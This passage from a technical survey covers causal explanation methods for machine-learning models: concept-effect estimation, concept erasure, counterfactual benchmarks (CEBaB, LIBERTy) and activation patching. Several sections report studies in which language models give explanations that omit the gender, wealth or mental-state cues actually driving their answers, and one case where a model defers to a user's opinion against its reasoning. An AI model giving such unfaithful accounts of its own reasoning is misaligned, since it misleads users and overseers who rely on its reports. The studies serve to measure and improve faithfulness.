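They justify the positive score for credit by the chance that the bank did check Alice's credit. However, their numbers imply that about 78 per cent of this score comes from cases where the bank never checks it. Some draws change gender and credit together, and the method then attributes the new decision to both variables, even when changing gender alone would have been enough.

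The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a variable's score is positive exactly when the variable is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The settings used for Alice can't meet those conditions. In the version of the bank example without chance, those settings would still give her credit a positive score, although her credit is not an actual cause.

The method gave the expected results in all ten checks on an artificial model with known causes. In a test of scale, exact search reached its 60-minute limit at about 17 variables, while sampling continued until there were between 73 and 145. Sampling identified the correct cause more than 85 per cent of the time up to about 60 variables. The scale test used only the run with alternative values, because Halpern's definition has no counterpart to the other run.

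Two further applications have no known right answer. In a simulated epidemic, the but-for test could not separate the effects of lockdown and masks, whereas the new method assigned lockdown about twice as much responsibility as masks. The method also ran on a deployed valuation model trained on millions of records. Urbaniak and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is feasible, not that it is correct.

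Sampling can miss a dependence that appears only with a rare witness set, and in the worst case finding it may take as long as exact search. The scores also depend on how the user samples suspects, witnesses and alternative values. Most importantly, the method needs a complete probabilistic causal model that can simulate counterfactuals, and Urbaniak and colleagues leave open how to establish that such a model is correct.

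## Measuring how much a concept changes a language model's output

An investigator can cover the pixels that show a cat's face, but the properties people care about in a text are seldom confined to one place. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) discusses a model that labels news articles as positive or negative. Someone may want to know whether the label depends on which politician an article is about. Deleting the politician's name would not answer this, because a classifier could probably still tell who the article was about from the rest of it. A method that scores single words therefore splits the politician's influence across dozens of words.

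The only way to change a concept such as the patient's gender in a doctor's note or the politician in an article is to write a different text. Any measure of the concept's effect on a model's output therefore depends on some account of how concepts give rise to texts.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept C on a model f as

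CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

They worked with images, but X can also be a text. The letter g stands for the process that produces X from its concepts and some noise, and E_g is an average over what that process produces. The effect depends on both f and g. For example, pasting a stock picture of a car into street photographs is a different process from photographing streets with cars in them, and the same classifier may respond differently to the resulting images.

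The individual version concerns one text x. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, write it as

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), noise = ε] − f(x)

where ε is the noise that went into x, such as the author's style. This is the three-step calculation from the loan example with a text in place of an income. The first step is the obstacle, because nobody can recover the noise behind a real text. All the methods below are ways around this.

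The simplest alternative is to compare f's average output on texts with and without the concept. An invented set of 100 restaurant reviews shows how this can go wrong.

| | Praises the food | Criticises the food |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the service | 40 | 10 |
| Criticises the service | 10 | 40 |

Good restaurants tend to have both good food and good service, so reviews that praise one often praise the other. Suppose f returns 1 for any review that praises the food and 0 for the rest. If its average output is 0.8 for reviews that praise the service and 0.2 for those that don't, comparing the averages gives service an effect of 0.6. But the causal concept effect of service is zero, because rewriting only the remarks about service would never change the output.

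Goyal and colleagues found the same error in TCAV, an established explanation method that scores concepts using a network's internal activations. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour, and its predictions stayed the same when they recoloured the bars. But TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. When they balanced the colours, TCAV correctly gave colour a score of zero.

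### Making the model forget a concept

CausaLM leaves the text alone and changes how the model represents it. Feder and colleagues used BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, which a classifier then uses to make its prediction. They trained a second copy of BERT to minimise

L = L_language + L_control − λ·L_treated

- L_language is the error on BERT's original training tasks, such as guessing missing words.
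- L_control is the error in predicting the concepts that the representation should keep.
- L_treated is the error in predicting the concept it should lose. The minus sign rewards BERT for making this concept hard to predict, and λ sets the size of the reward.

For the restaurant reviews, service would be the treated concept and food the control. The estimated effect is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities from the two copies, averaged over the test texts. For example, if the probabilities for a text change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

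The method needs a causal graph to show which concepts to control, and labels for all of them. It also assumes that BERT's new representation loses all information about the treated concept and nothing else. Feder and colleagues propose checking this by testing which concepts a classifier can still predict from that representation. For some concepts, they could also compare the estimate with a known effect, obtained for example by swapping the gender of the person in a simple template sentence. They had no known effect for the topic of a review, since changing the topic means rewriting the whole text.

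Another problem is that the intervention happens before the classifier is trained. The estimate therefore compares two trained classifiers, and the second may have learned to compensate for the missing concept.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a way to erase a concept without retraining anything. It applies a fixed formula to the activations x:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the directions that vary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. After the edit, the average activation is the same for texts with and without the concept. The paper proves that a linear classifier cannot use the activations to predict the concept if and only if these averages are equal, and that no other linear edit makes them equal with a smaller average squared change to the activations.

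The main experiment erased information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the increase came from losing the part-of-speech information. An older, cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which would have greatly overstated the model's dependence on parts of speech.

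Another experiment in the same paper suggests that retraining matters for CausaLM. It erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict people's professions. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the altered representations raised the gap to 0.158. A method that trains a new classifier may measure how well a model can perform without a concept rather than how much the original model used it.

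LEACE has no counterpart to CausaLM's control concepts, so it is vulnerable to confounding. Suppose one activation is 1 when a review praises the food, another is 1 when it praises the service, and f returns the food activation. The food activation averages 0.8 in reviews that praise the service and 0.2 in the others. To erase service, LEACE makes these averages equal by subtracting 0.3 from the food activation in the first group and adding 0.3 in the second. The output for a review that praises both then falls from 1 to 0.7, although f doesn't use service. Feder and colleagues report a similar overestimate for an earlier linear eraser.

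Erasure can also leave too much behind. If an activation is 1 or −1 equally often in reviews that praise the service and always 0 in the rest, its average is zero in both groups and LEACE changes nothing. A network that squares the activation can still recover the concept perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee holds only across the whole dataset, not within each class of the task, so after gender is erased, a linear classifier might still be able to tell male nurses from female ones.

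### Comparing with a different text

Matching compares each text with a real text that has a different value of the concept but is otherwise similar. For a review that praises both food and service, a suitable match is one of the ten that praise the food and criticise the service. The example model returns 1 for both, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct.

Matching works only if the investigator knows all the confounding concepts and can find texts that agree on them. Four concepts with three possible opinions on each give 81 kinds of review, and some may not occur at all. Two matched reviews will also differ in length, style and the dishes they describe. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) found in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that averaging over ten matches reduces the influence of these differences.

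Gat and colleagues also trained a model to choose better matches. It learns to treat a review as similar to versions in which ChatGPT has changed only the remarks about the service, and to real reviews that share its confounding concepts. It learns to treat the review as dissimilar to versions in which ChatGPT has changed something else, such as the remarks about the décor.

Their other method has a language model write the counterfactual text for every review, using a prompt that specifies which concept to change and which to hold fixed. In one example, a diner praises the lobster and the décor but complains about a rude waiter. The rewritten review has a friendly waiter and is otherwise unchanged. On restaurant reviews, this method gave more accurate estimates than matching, but matching was up to 1,000 times faster.

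Gat and colleagues give a theoretical argument for such methods. They call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while any method that uses only observed data gets the order wrong in some cases. The first proof assumes that f's average output on the approximate counterfactuals equals its average output under a real intervention. A language model's rewrites may not satisfy that condition. When asked to make the waiter friendly, the language model may also make the praise for the lobster warmer or tidy up the grammar, and f may respond to those changes. Having the language model rewrite some reviews without changing any opinions would show how much f responds to the rewriting itself.

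### Which other concepts should change

An investigator who changes one concept must decide which others to hold fixed. Gat and colleagues use the causal graph to make this decision. Confounders, which influence both the concept and the rest of the text, stay fixed. Mediators, through which the concept has some of its effect, should change if the investigator wants the total effect and stay fixed if the investigator wants only the direct effect.

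Suppose commentators use hostile adjectives in 70 per cent of articles about one politician and 40 per cent of articles about another, because of who the politicians are. A classifier labels an article negative whenever it contains such adjectives, regardless of the names in it. If the articles about the first politician were about the second instead, and the adjectives changed as they would in real articles, the share labelled negative would fall by 30 percentage points. If only the name changed and the adjectives stayed the same, no label would change.

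Testing whether the classifier is biased against the first politician requires the direct effect, which is zero, while using the classifier to compare how the press treats the two politicians requires the total effect. To estimate either effect, we must decide which words belong to which concept. For the total effect, we must also know how commentators choose their adjectives.

Published definitions of the causal concept effect differ on whether changing one concept may also change others. Goyal and colleagues assume that an investigator can change one concept while holding all the others fixed, which gives a direct effect. Toker and colleagues let the change affect other concepts through the causal graph before a language model writes the new text, which gives a total effect. Two papers can therefore report different causal concept effects for the same model and concept without either being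 wrong.

### Testing a language model's own explanations

Language models can also explain their answers in words, usually by citing concepts. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests these explanations by comparing the concepts a model cites with the concepts that change its answers.

In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It preferred the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. With the genders swapped and everything else the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

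The test gives each concept C in a question x two scores:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of KL( P(answer | x with C = c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

EE(x, C) = average over versions of x of P(explanation cites C)

CE is the concept's causal effect, and EE is the effect that the explanations imply. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero if they are identical. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question, so it runs from −1 to 1. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

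The procedure has four steps:

1. A second language model, here GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question and their possible values.
2. GPT-4o edits the question to replace or remove one concept at a time.
3. The tested model answers the original and every edited version 50 times, with explanations, and GPT-4o judges which concepts each explanation cites.
4. A statistical model estimates the effects and the correlations. It assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size across questions, which makes the estimates less noisy.

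Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The table gives the faithfulness scores with 90 per cent intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

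The oldest model scored highest on both, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure of the order.

Individual questions are more informative. One describes a rich man and a poor man helping with a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that there was no way to tell. When GPT-4o removed the information about wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to avoid such judgements when a question mentions social identity, and that the explanations hid this by attributing the answers to the question's ambiguity.

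A medical question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers of any concept (0.32), but no explanation cited it. Every explanation cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

A high score doesn't rule out a hidden influence. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question, although only 2 per cent of its explanations mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. The score is a correlation, so it also ignores the size of the effects. Claude scored 0.45 on the same question even though all three concepts had almost no effect (about 0.03 each).

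The method also depends heavily on the model that edits the questions. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o's edits were generally good but sometimes contained errors. They also acknowledge that the method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. If a question says that a patient is a woman and that she is pregnant, removing the first fact changes nothing, because the second implies it. Gender would then appear to have no effect, and an explanation that cited it would wrongly count as unfaithful.

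### Newer models and other tests

Matton's group returned to the problem of faulty edits in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026). They report that the editing model often mixed up which answer referred to which person in the BBQ questions. They renamed the people Person 1 and Person 2, which made the test more valid. On 100 questions, Qwen3.5-9B then scored 0.78, Qwen3.5-27B 0.73 and Gemma 4 12B 0.62. These scores are not comparable with those from 2025 because they also changed how they measured effects.

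They then tried to make the model's answers fit its explanations. Their method removes every concept that the explanation didn't cite and has the model answer again. In a test where the user hinted at a preferred answer, this raised the faithfulness score from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. On BBQ it raised Gemma's score from 0.62 to 0.82 but left Qwen3.5-9B's almost unchanged, partly because Qwen3.5-9B cited different concepts each time it answered the same question. The method can't help when an explanation cites a concept that had no influence. On BBQ, one auxiliary model both selected the concepts to remove and helped score the result, so the test could have missed some of the auxiliary model's mistakes.

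Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to changing one concept at a time, because this can't test what an explanation implies about combinations. They also applied Matton and colleagues' editing method to breast cancer records and got medically inconsistent patients. Their own test uses pairs of real records that differ in at most two features. A second model predicts how the tested model will answer the altered case, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

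gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.3. Across 7,000 pairs, the gain was between 0.11 and 0.37 for all 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model's own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that other models don't have.

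Some explanations were badly misleading. For 5 to 15 per cent of all explanations, depending on the model that gave them, all five predicting models made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car could either go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases.

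This test avoids impossible patients, but it measures something broader than the effect of a concept. An explanation can pass by correctly describing the model's behaviour, even if it is wrong about the computation that produces that behaviour.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models, because the models' answers vary from run to run and can change when someone removes a comma. Collecting 50 answers to each version, as Matton and colleagues did, largely deals with the variation between runs but not the sensitivity to wording, since any edit to a concept also changes the wording.

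The choice of editor may have little effect on the score. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies a similar test to models that answer questions about images, by editing the objects that an explanation cites. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash's score was 0.47 to 0.59 with one image editor and 0.49 to 0.60 with another. However, the two editors could share the same faults.

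Researchers can also ask the tested model itself to edit the text so that its answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models do this more successfully. Prompting the models to work from a rationale made their edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the models' answers.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this kind of test as a training goal. It trains a model to write reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. In one example, the trained model first wrote reasoning for "yes", then wrote that it was deferring to the user's opinion and answered "no". Without the user's opinion in the question, it answered "yes", as its reasoning had implied.

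## CEBaB and LIBERTy: two benchmarks with counterfactual texts

Real texts don't come with counterfactual versions, so a benchmark for concept effects has to supply them. CEBaB and LIBERTy both contain pairs of texts that differ in a known concept. Running f on both texts gives a reference effect, and researchers can measure how close each explanation method comes to it. People wrote CEBaB's counterfactual texts, while LIBERTy's come from an explicit causal model. Counterfactuals written by a language model gave the best estimates on CEBaB and some of the worst on LIBERTy.

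### CEBaB: restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) starts from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews to make one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or absent while keeping everything else the same. The originals and rewrites together total 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99 per cent of the edits, the majority label matched the goal of the edit.

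Changing a review's assessment of the food from negative to positive raised the workers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and doing the same for service raised them by 0.98. The same changes raised the predictions of a BERT model trained on the reviews by 1.90 and 1.42 stars, so BERT was more sensitive to service than the workers were. A method that reported an effect of 0.98 for service would therefore be wrong about BERT, even though it matched the workers' ratings. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues score explanations against changes in the model's output rather than in human ratings.

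The edits are only approximate counterfactuals. One pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The diner's whole verdict changes and the rating goes from one star to five, but according to the majority labels, the only change is that a negative view of the ambiance disappears. In 176 cases, the dataset has two edits of the same review with the same goal. Most of these pairs received ratings within one star of each other, but one star is more than the average effect of improving the ambiance (0.93 stars). The reference effect for a single review is therefore rough, though averages over many reviews are more reliable.

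### Measuring the error

A classifier returns a probability for each rating, so a reference effect is a list of changes in probability. Suppose there are only three ratings (bad, neutral and good), and better service changes their probabilities by (−0.2, 0, 0.2). CEBaB uses three measures of how far an estimate is from this:

- Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects. It is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are opposite.
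- L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between them.
- Norm difference compares only their sizes.

If the true effect is (−0.2, 0, 0.2), an estimate of (−0.1, 0, 0.1) has the right direction but half the size. Its cosine distance is 0, and its L2 distance and norm difference are both 0.14. An estimate of (0.2, 0, −0.2) has the right size but the opposite direction, so its cosine distance is 2, its L2 distance is 0.57 and its norm difference is 0.

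Abraham and colleagues compared seven methods, including a simple baseline called Approx. For each concept change, Approx finds a real review whose predicted concept values match those of the desired counterfactual, and compares f's output on that review with its output on the original. The table shows the methods' errors for BERT with five possible ratings. S-Learner is a regression that predicts f's output from the concepts, and INLP is an older linear erasure method than LEACE.

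| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx (matching) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Difference between average outputs | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guesses | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Only S-Learner and INLP matched the baseline, or beat it by more than a trivial amount, on any measure. TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which divides credit among concepts by Shapley values, were no better than random guessing at finding the direction of an effect. Even CausaLM, which controls for a confounding concept, was no better than random guessing at estimating the size of an effect.

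The comparison was not entirely fair to these methods. Approx and S-Learner receive the new value of the concept, whereas TCAV and ConceptSHAP produce the same output whether a review's praise for the food is changed to criticism or removed. CausaLM and INLP estimate only the effect of removing a concept, but the benchmark also tests changes from negative to positive. These methods did poorly on CEBaB partly because they were designed to estimate something else.

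Gat and colleagues later used CEBaB to test counterfactuals written by language models. They explained five classifiers, including two versions of Llama 2, and averaged the three error measures. ChatGPT's rewrites had an error of 0.32, compared with 0.58 for Approx and 0.52 for a matching model they had trained. The lowest error, 0.28, came from T5, a much smaller language model that they had trained on CEBaB's human edits.

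### LIBERTy: texts generated from equations

In LIBERTy, released in January 2026, Toker and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown noise by creating the texts themselves and recording the noise as they do so.

They first write a structural causal model of the concepts. One of their datasets consists of interviews with nurses, and in its equations a nurse's department depends on gender G (0 for women, 1 for men), race R (0 to 3) and noise:

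department = round(0.5·G + 0.4·R + 0.4 + noise)

The result is limited to the range 0 to 3, where 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. Similar equations determine the other concepts.

The language model GPT-4o then turns the concept values into a text. It also receives a template, which sets the structure of the text, and a persona, which supplies incidental details about the person. The template and persona serve as the noise in the text itself. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word. With random sampling, the same concept values could produce a completely different story each time, and the randomness couldn't be held fixed because it wouldn't be recorded.

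To create a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one concept, keep all noise terms fixed, recompute the concepts that depend on the changed one, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same template and persona. In a published example, James is an African American nurse in a psychiatric department. A noise term of 0.7 would explain his department, since 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6, which rounds to 2. If James becomes a woman, the sum falls to 1.1, which rounds to 1. The new interview is therefore with a female nurse in intensive care, who is still 43 and has worked for ten years.

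Some other details change too. James originally trained as a registered nurse and later chose to work as a licensed practical nurse. The woman in the counterfactual trained as a licensed practical nurse from the start. Neither the new gender nor the new department requires this difference, so the reference effect may include f's response to an incidental change in wording.

### Datasets, models and methods

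LIBERTy has three datasets, with about 3,250 pairs of texts between them. The texts average between 310 and 350 words.

| Dataset | Form of the text | What f predicts | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 7, such as gender, department and seniority |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms |
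| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant, at three levels | 8, such as race, education and work experience |

The workplace graph is adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota. In the disease data, the label comes first because the disease causes the symptoms. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the personas and derived many of the templates from real Reddit posts and personal statements.

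Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three of them, DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on LIBERTy texts. They gave the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions.

LIBERTy tests eight explanation methods. One has Gemini rewrite the text, and five use matching. Of the matching methods, Approx and a variant called ConVecs compare predicted concepts, and the others compare a language model's numerical representations of whole texts. The best of these, FT Match, uses a copy of DeBERTa trained on the same prediction task as the explained models. LIBERTy applies the seventh method, LEACE, only to the disease data, and uses the eighth, a combination of ConceptSHAP and TCAV, only to rank concepts across a whole dataset.

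### Error distance and order-faithfulness

LIBERTy reports two scores. Error distance is the average of CEBaB's three error measures, so lower is better. Order-faithfulness turns Gat and colleagues' requirement that explanations rank effects correctly into a number. For two concept changes on the same text, let e₁ and e₂ be the reference effects on one output class, and m₁ and m₂ the method's estimates. Then

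order-faithfulness = share of comparisons in which sign(e₁ − e₂) = sign(m₁ − m₂)

taken over pairs of changes, output classes and texts. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing the order scores about 0.5.

The two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose two changes raise the probability of "recommended" by 0.30 and 0.10. A method that gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has the order right, but its errors are 0.6 and 0.4. A method that gives 0.15 and 0.20 has errors of only 0.15 and 0.10, but the order is wrong. The right order is needed to decide which of two biases to fix first, and the right size to decide whether a bias is small enough to tolerate. Order-faithfulness can also be used to test methods whose scores have no natural unit.

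### The rankings reverse

The next table compares methods of the same kind on both benchmarks. The CEBaB errors come from Gat and colleagues, who used one counterfactual or match per review. The LIBERTy scores are averages over the three datasets and five explained models, with three matches per text. Because the models and texts differ, only the rankings can be compared between the benchmarks.

| Method | CEBaB error | LIBERTy error | LIBERTy order-faithfulness |
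|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concepts (Approx) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on the prediction task | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Model-written counterfactuals ranked first among these methods on CEBaB but last on LIBERTy. Matching with an encoder trained on the prediction task had an error of 0.66 on CEBaB, the same as picking a random review with the new concept value, but it had the lowest average error on all three LIBERTy datasets. LEACE, an erasure method, scored 0.65 and 0.46 on the disease data, which was no better than model-written counterfactuals.

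The rankings of concepts across whole datasets followed a similar pattern. FT Match had higher order-faithfulness than model-written counterfactuals for workplace violence (0.86 versus 0.77), diseases (0.88 versus 0.48) and CVs (0.78 versus 0.60). Gemini's counterfactuals evidently didn't meet the condition under which Gat and colleagues proved such methods order-faithful.

The reversal is not uniform, however. In explaining GPT-4o on CV screening, Gemini's rewrites had the lowest error of any method (0.43, against 0.50 for FT Match) but still had the lowest order-faithfulness.

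### Is an edit the wrong target?

Toker and colleagues argue that the two benchmarks have different targets. Crowdworkers edited the texts for CEBaB, and a language model given the same task makes similar edits, especially in short, simple texts. A low error on CEBaB would then show only that the model edits as people do. LIBERTy's references come from interventions in the process that generates the texts. They argue that matching does well on LIBERTy because the matched texts come from the same process.

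Gat and colleagues' results give this some support. The most accurate generator on CEBaB was the small model trained on the crowdworkers' edits. Gat and colleagues also built a second benchmark, in which GPT-4 edited tweets to suggest a different age, gender or job for the writer. On this benchmark, ChatGPT's edits had an error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method, but the researchers warned that a language model had also written the reference texts.

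Someone who edits James's interview to make him a woman would probably leave the department alone, and so would measure something close to the direct effect of gender. LIBERTy measures the total effect, which includes the move to intensive care. A bias audit needs the direct effect, so a poor score on LIBERTy doesn't show that rewriting is unsuitable for one. In CEBaB's causal graph, the four concepts don't influence one another, so the direct and total effects are the same.

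But different targets can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting did worst on the disease data, where the targets hardly differ. Of the seven symptoms, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom, headache. If an intervention changes dizziness, the equations leave every other symptom as it was, as a careful editor would. Yet Gemini's rewrites had an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36 on these data. Even with DeBERTa as the explained model, the order-faithfulness was only 0.47, about the same as guessing, and for Llama 3.1 it was 0.10, much worse. Ties may account for some of this, because if the rewrites don't change Llama's answer, all the estimated effects are zero, and their differences can't match the sign of any real difference.

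Information about the causal graph didn't help Gemini much either. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data. Asking only for the change gave an error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. Adding the concepts' causal roles (which to hold fixed and which might need to change) gave 0.57 and 0.54. Listing the concepts without their roles did slightly better, at 0.54 and 0.58. Toker and colleagues still describe the prompt with causal roles as the best and used it in their main experiments. The differences between the prompts are too small to explain the reversal.

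Writing style is another possible cause. GPT-4o wrote every text in LIBERTy, including those used for matching and for training three of the explained models, while Gemini wrote the edits. If the change of writer affects f's output, it will distort the estimated effect. Having GPT-4o make the edits would test this.

FT Match had an error of only 0.16 when the explained model was, like its own encoder, a DeBERTa trained on the same task. For GPT-4o the error was 0.48, close to the 0.52 of ConVecs. The two DeBERTas probably group texts in similar ways, so part of FT Match's lead comes from resembling the explained model. That doesn't make its estimates for DeBERTa wrong, but it is likely to be less accurate for a very different model.

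### What the models respond to

Toker and colleagues also used the text pairs to measure how much each concept affects the models, by adding up the absolute changes in the output probabilities. They concluded that demographic concepts have little effect on some language models, such as GPT-4o, probably because of how their developers trained them to behave. In CV screening, changing the applicant's gender had an effect of 0.21 on GPT-4o and between 0.36 and 0.43 on the three models trained on the data.

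The workplace data fit this conclusion less well. Changing a nurse's race had an effect of 0.72 on GPT-4o, more than on any other model and more than the effect of 0.48 on the true label. Much of GPT-4o's response may be indirect, since race influences the department in the equations and changing the department had an effect of 1.20. Llama 3.1 reacted weakly to race, gender and age, but it reacted just as weakly to department and seniority, so its low scores aren't evidence that it is less sensitive to demographic concepts in particular.

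### Limits of the reference effects

GPT-4o generated LIBERTy's texts and didn't always include every concept. Thirteen people checked a sample and found that the texts stated or implied 94 per cent of the concept values overall, but only 85 per cent in the CVs. If a text leaves out the concept that the intervention changes, the reference effect reflects only the other differences between the texts. The checkers also rated how plausible each pair was as an original and its counterfactual, giving an average of 4.4 out of 5.

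Toker and colleagues also chose the causal graphs and the numbers in them. For example, the CV equations code race from 0 to 3 and, for each step, add 0.4 to an applicant's education level before noise and rounding. They reply that the equations needn't match the real world, because a faithful explanation describes the model, not the world. f's response to each pair of texts is indeed a fact about f, but a total effect also depends on the equations. Suppose f looks only at education. If the equations gave gender a weaker influence on education, the reference effect of gender would shrink, even though f would be the same. A different set of equations could therefore change which methods score well. FT Match had the lowest average error with all three graphs, which is some reassurance.

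Another weakness is that GPT-4o generated all the texts, so they share its writing style. GPT-4o is also one of the five models under test, so it is evaluated on its own writing. A second version of the texts from another model would show whether the rankings depend on the generator.

The explained models were already old when the benchmark appeared, and by late 2026 they were several generations behind. Adding newer models would take little compute, because the reference effects for each one require only one run on each of about 4,300 texts. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used the disease texts with somewhat newer models, including Gemini 2 Flash and Qwen3-14B, but they were trying to infer a causal graph of how each model gets from the symptoms it recognises to a diagnosis. LIBERTy's graph describes how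 the texts were produced, so it can't be used to check the inferred graphs. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues instead tested whether their graphs were stable and whether the causes in them predicted the other concepts and the model's answer.

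## Interventions on a network's internal activations

An explanation of how a model gets from symptoms to a diagnosis is a claim about what happens between its input and its output. Researchers can test such a claim by overwriting some of the network's activations partway through a run. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that does this, aims to work out which algorithms trained networks carry out.

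The inside of a network seems well suited to causal explanation because anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation exactly and set it to any value, whereas nobody can recover the noise behind a real restaurant review or set a bank customer's income by hand. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) therefore described networks as "completely closed and controlled systems". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers also know the low-level causal facts in advance, because the weights determine every step. But a person can't understand a network from a list of several billion multiplications. A useful explanation has to be far simpler than the network and still predict the effects of interventions on it.

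### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component of the network, such as a layer, and measures how the output changes. In practice, removing a component means overwriting its activations with uninformative values, such as zeros, noise or their average over many inputs. Concept erasure is a kind of ablation that removes only the information about one concept.

The replacement values may be ones that the network never produces, the same problem as LIME's impossible customers. Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because networks often have backup pathways. In the same way, an applicant with both a high income and a guarantor would still get the loan after losing just one of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and cites experiments in which other parts of a network made up for the ablated one.

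Activation patching replaces a component's activations with those it has for a different input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". A researcher runs the network on this sentence and on a second one in which Mary gives John the apple, then repeats the first run with one component's activations copied from the second. If the network's output shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the component affects how the network chooses between the two names.

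An interchange intervention replaces some of a network's activations with those from a run on another input. Each replacement is therefore a value that the component takes for some input, although no input may produce the resulting mixture of old and new activations. Some researchers use the broader term "activation patching" for any overwriting of activations.

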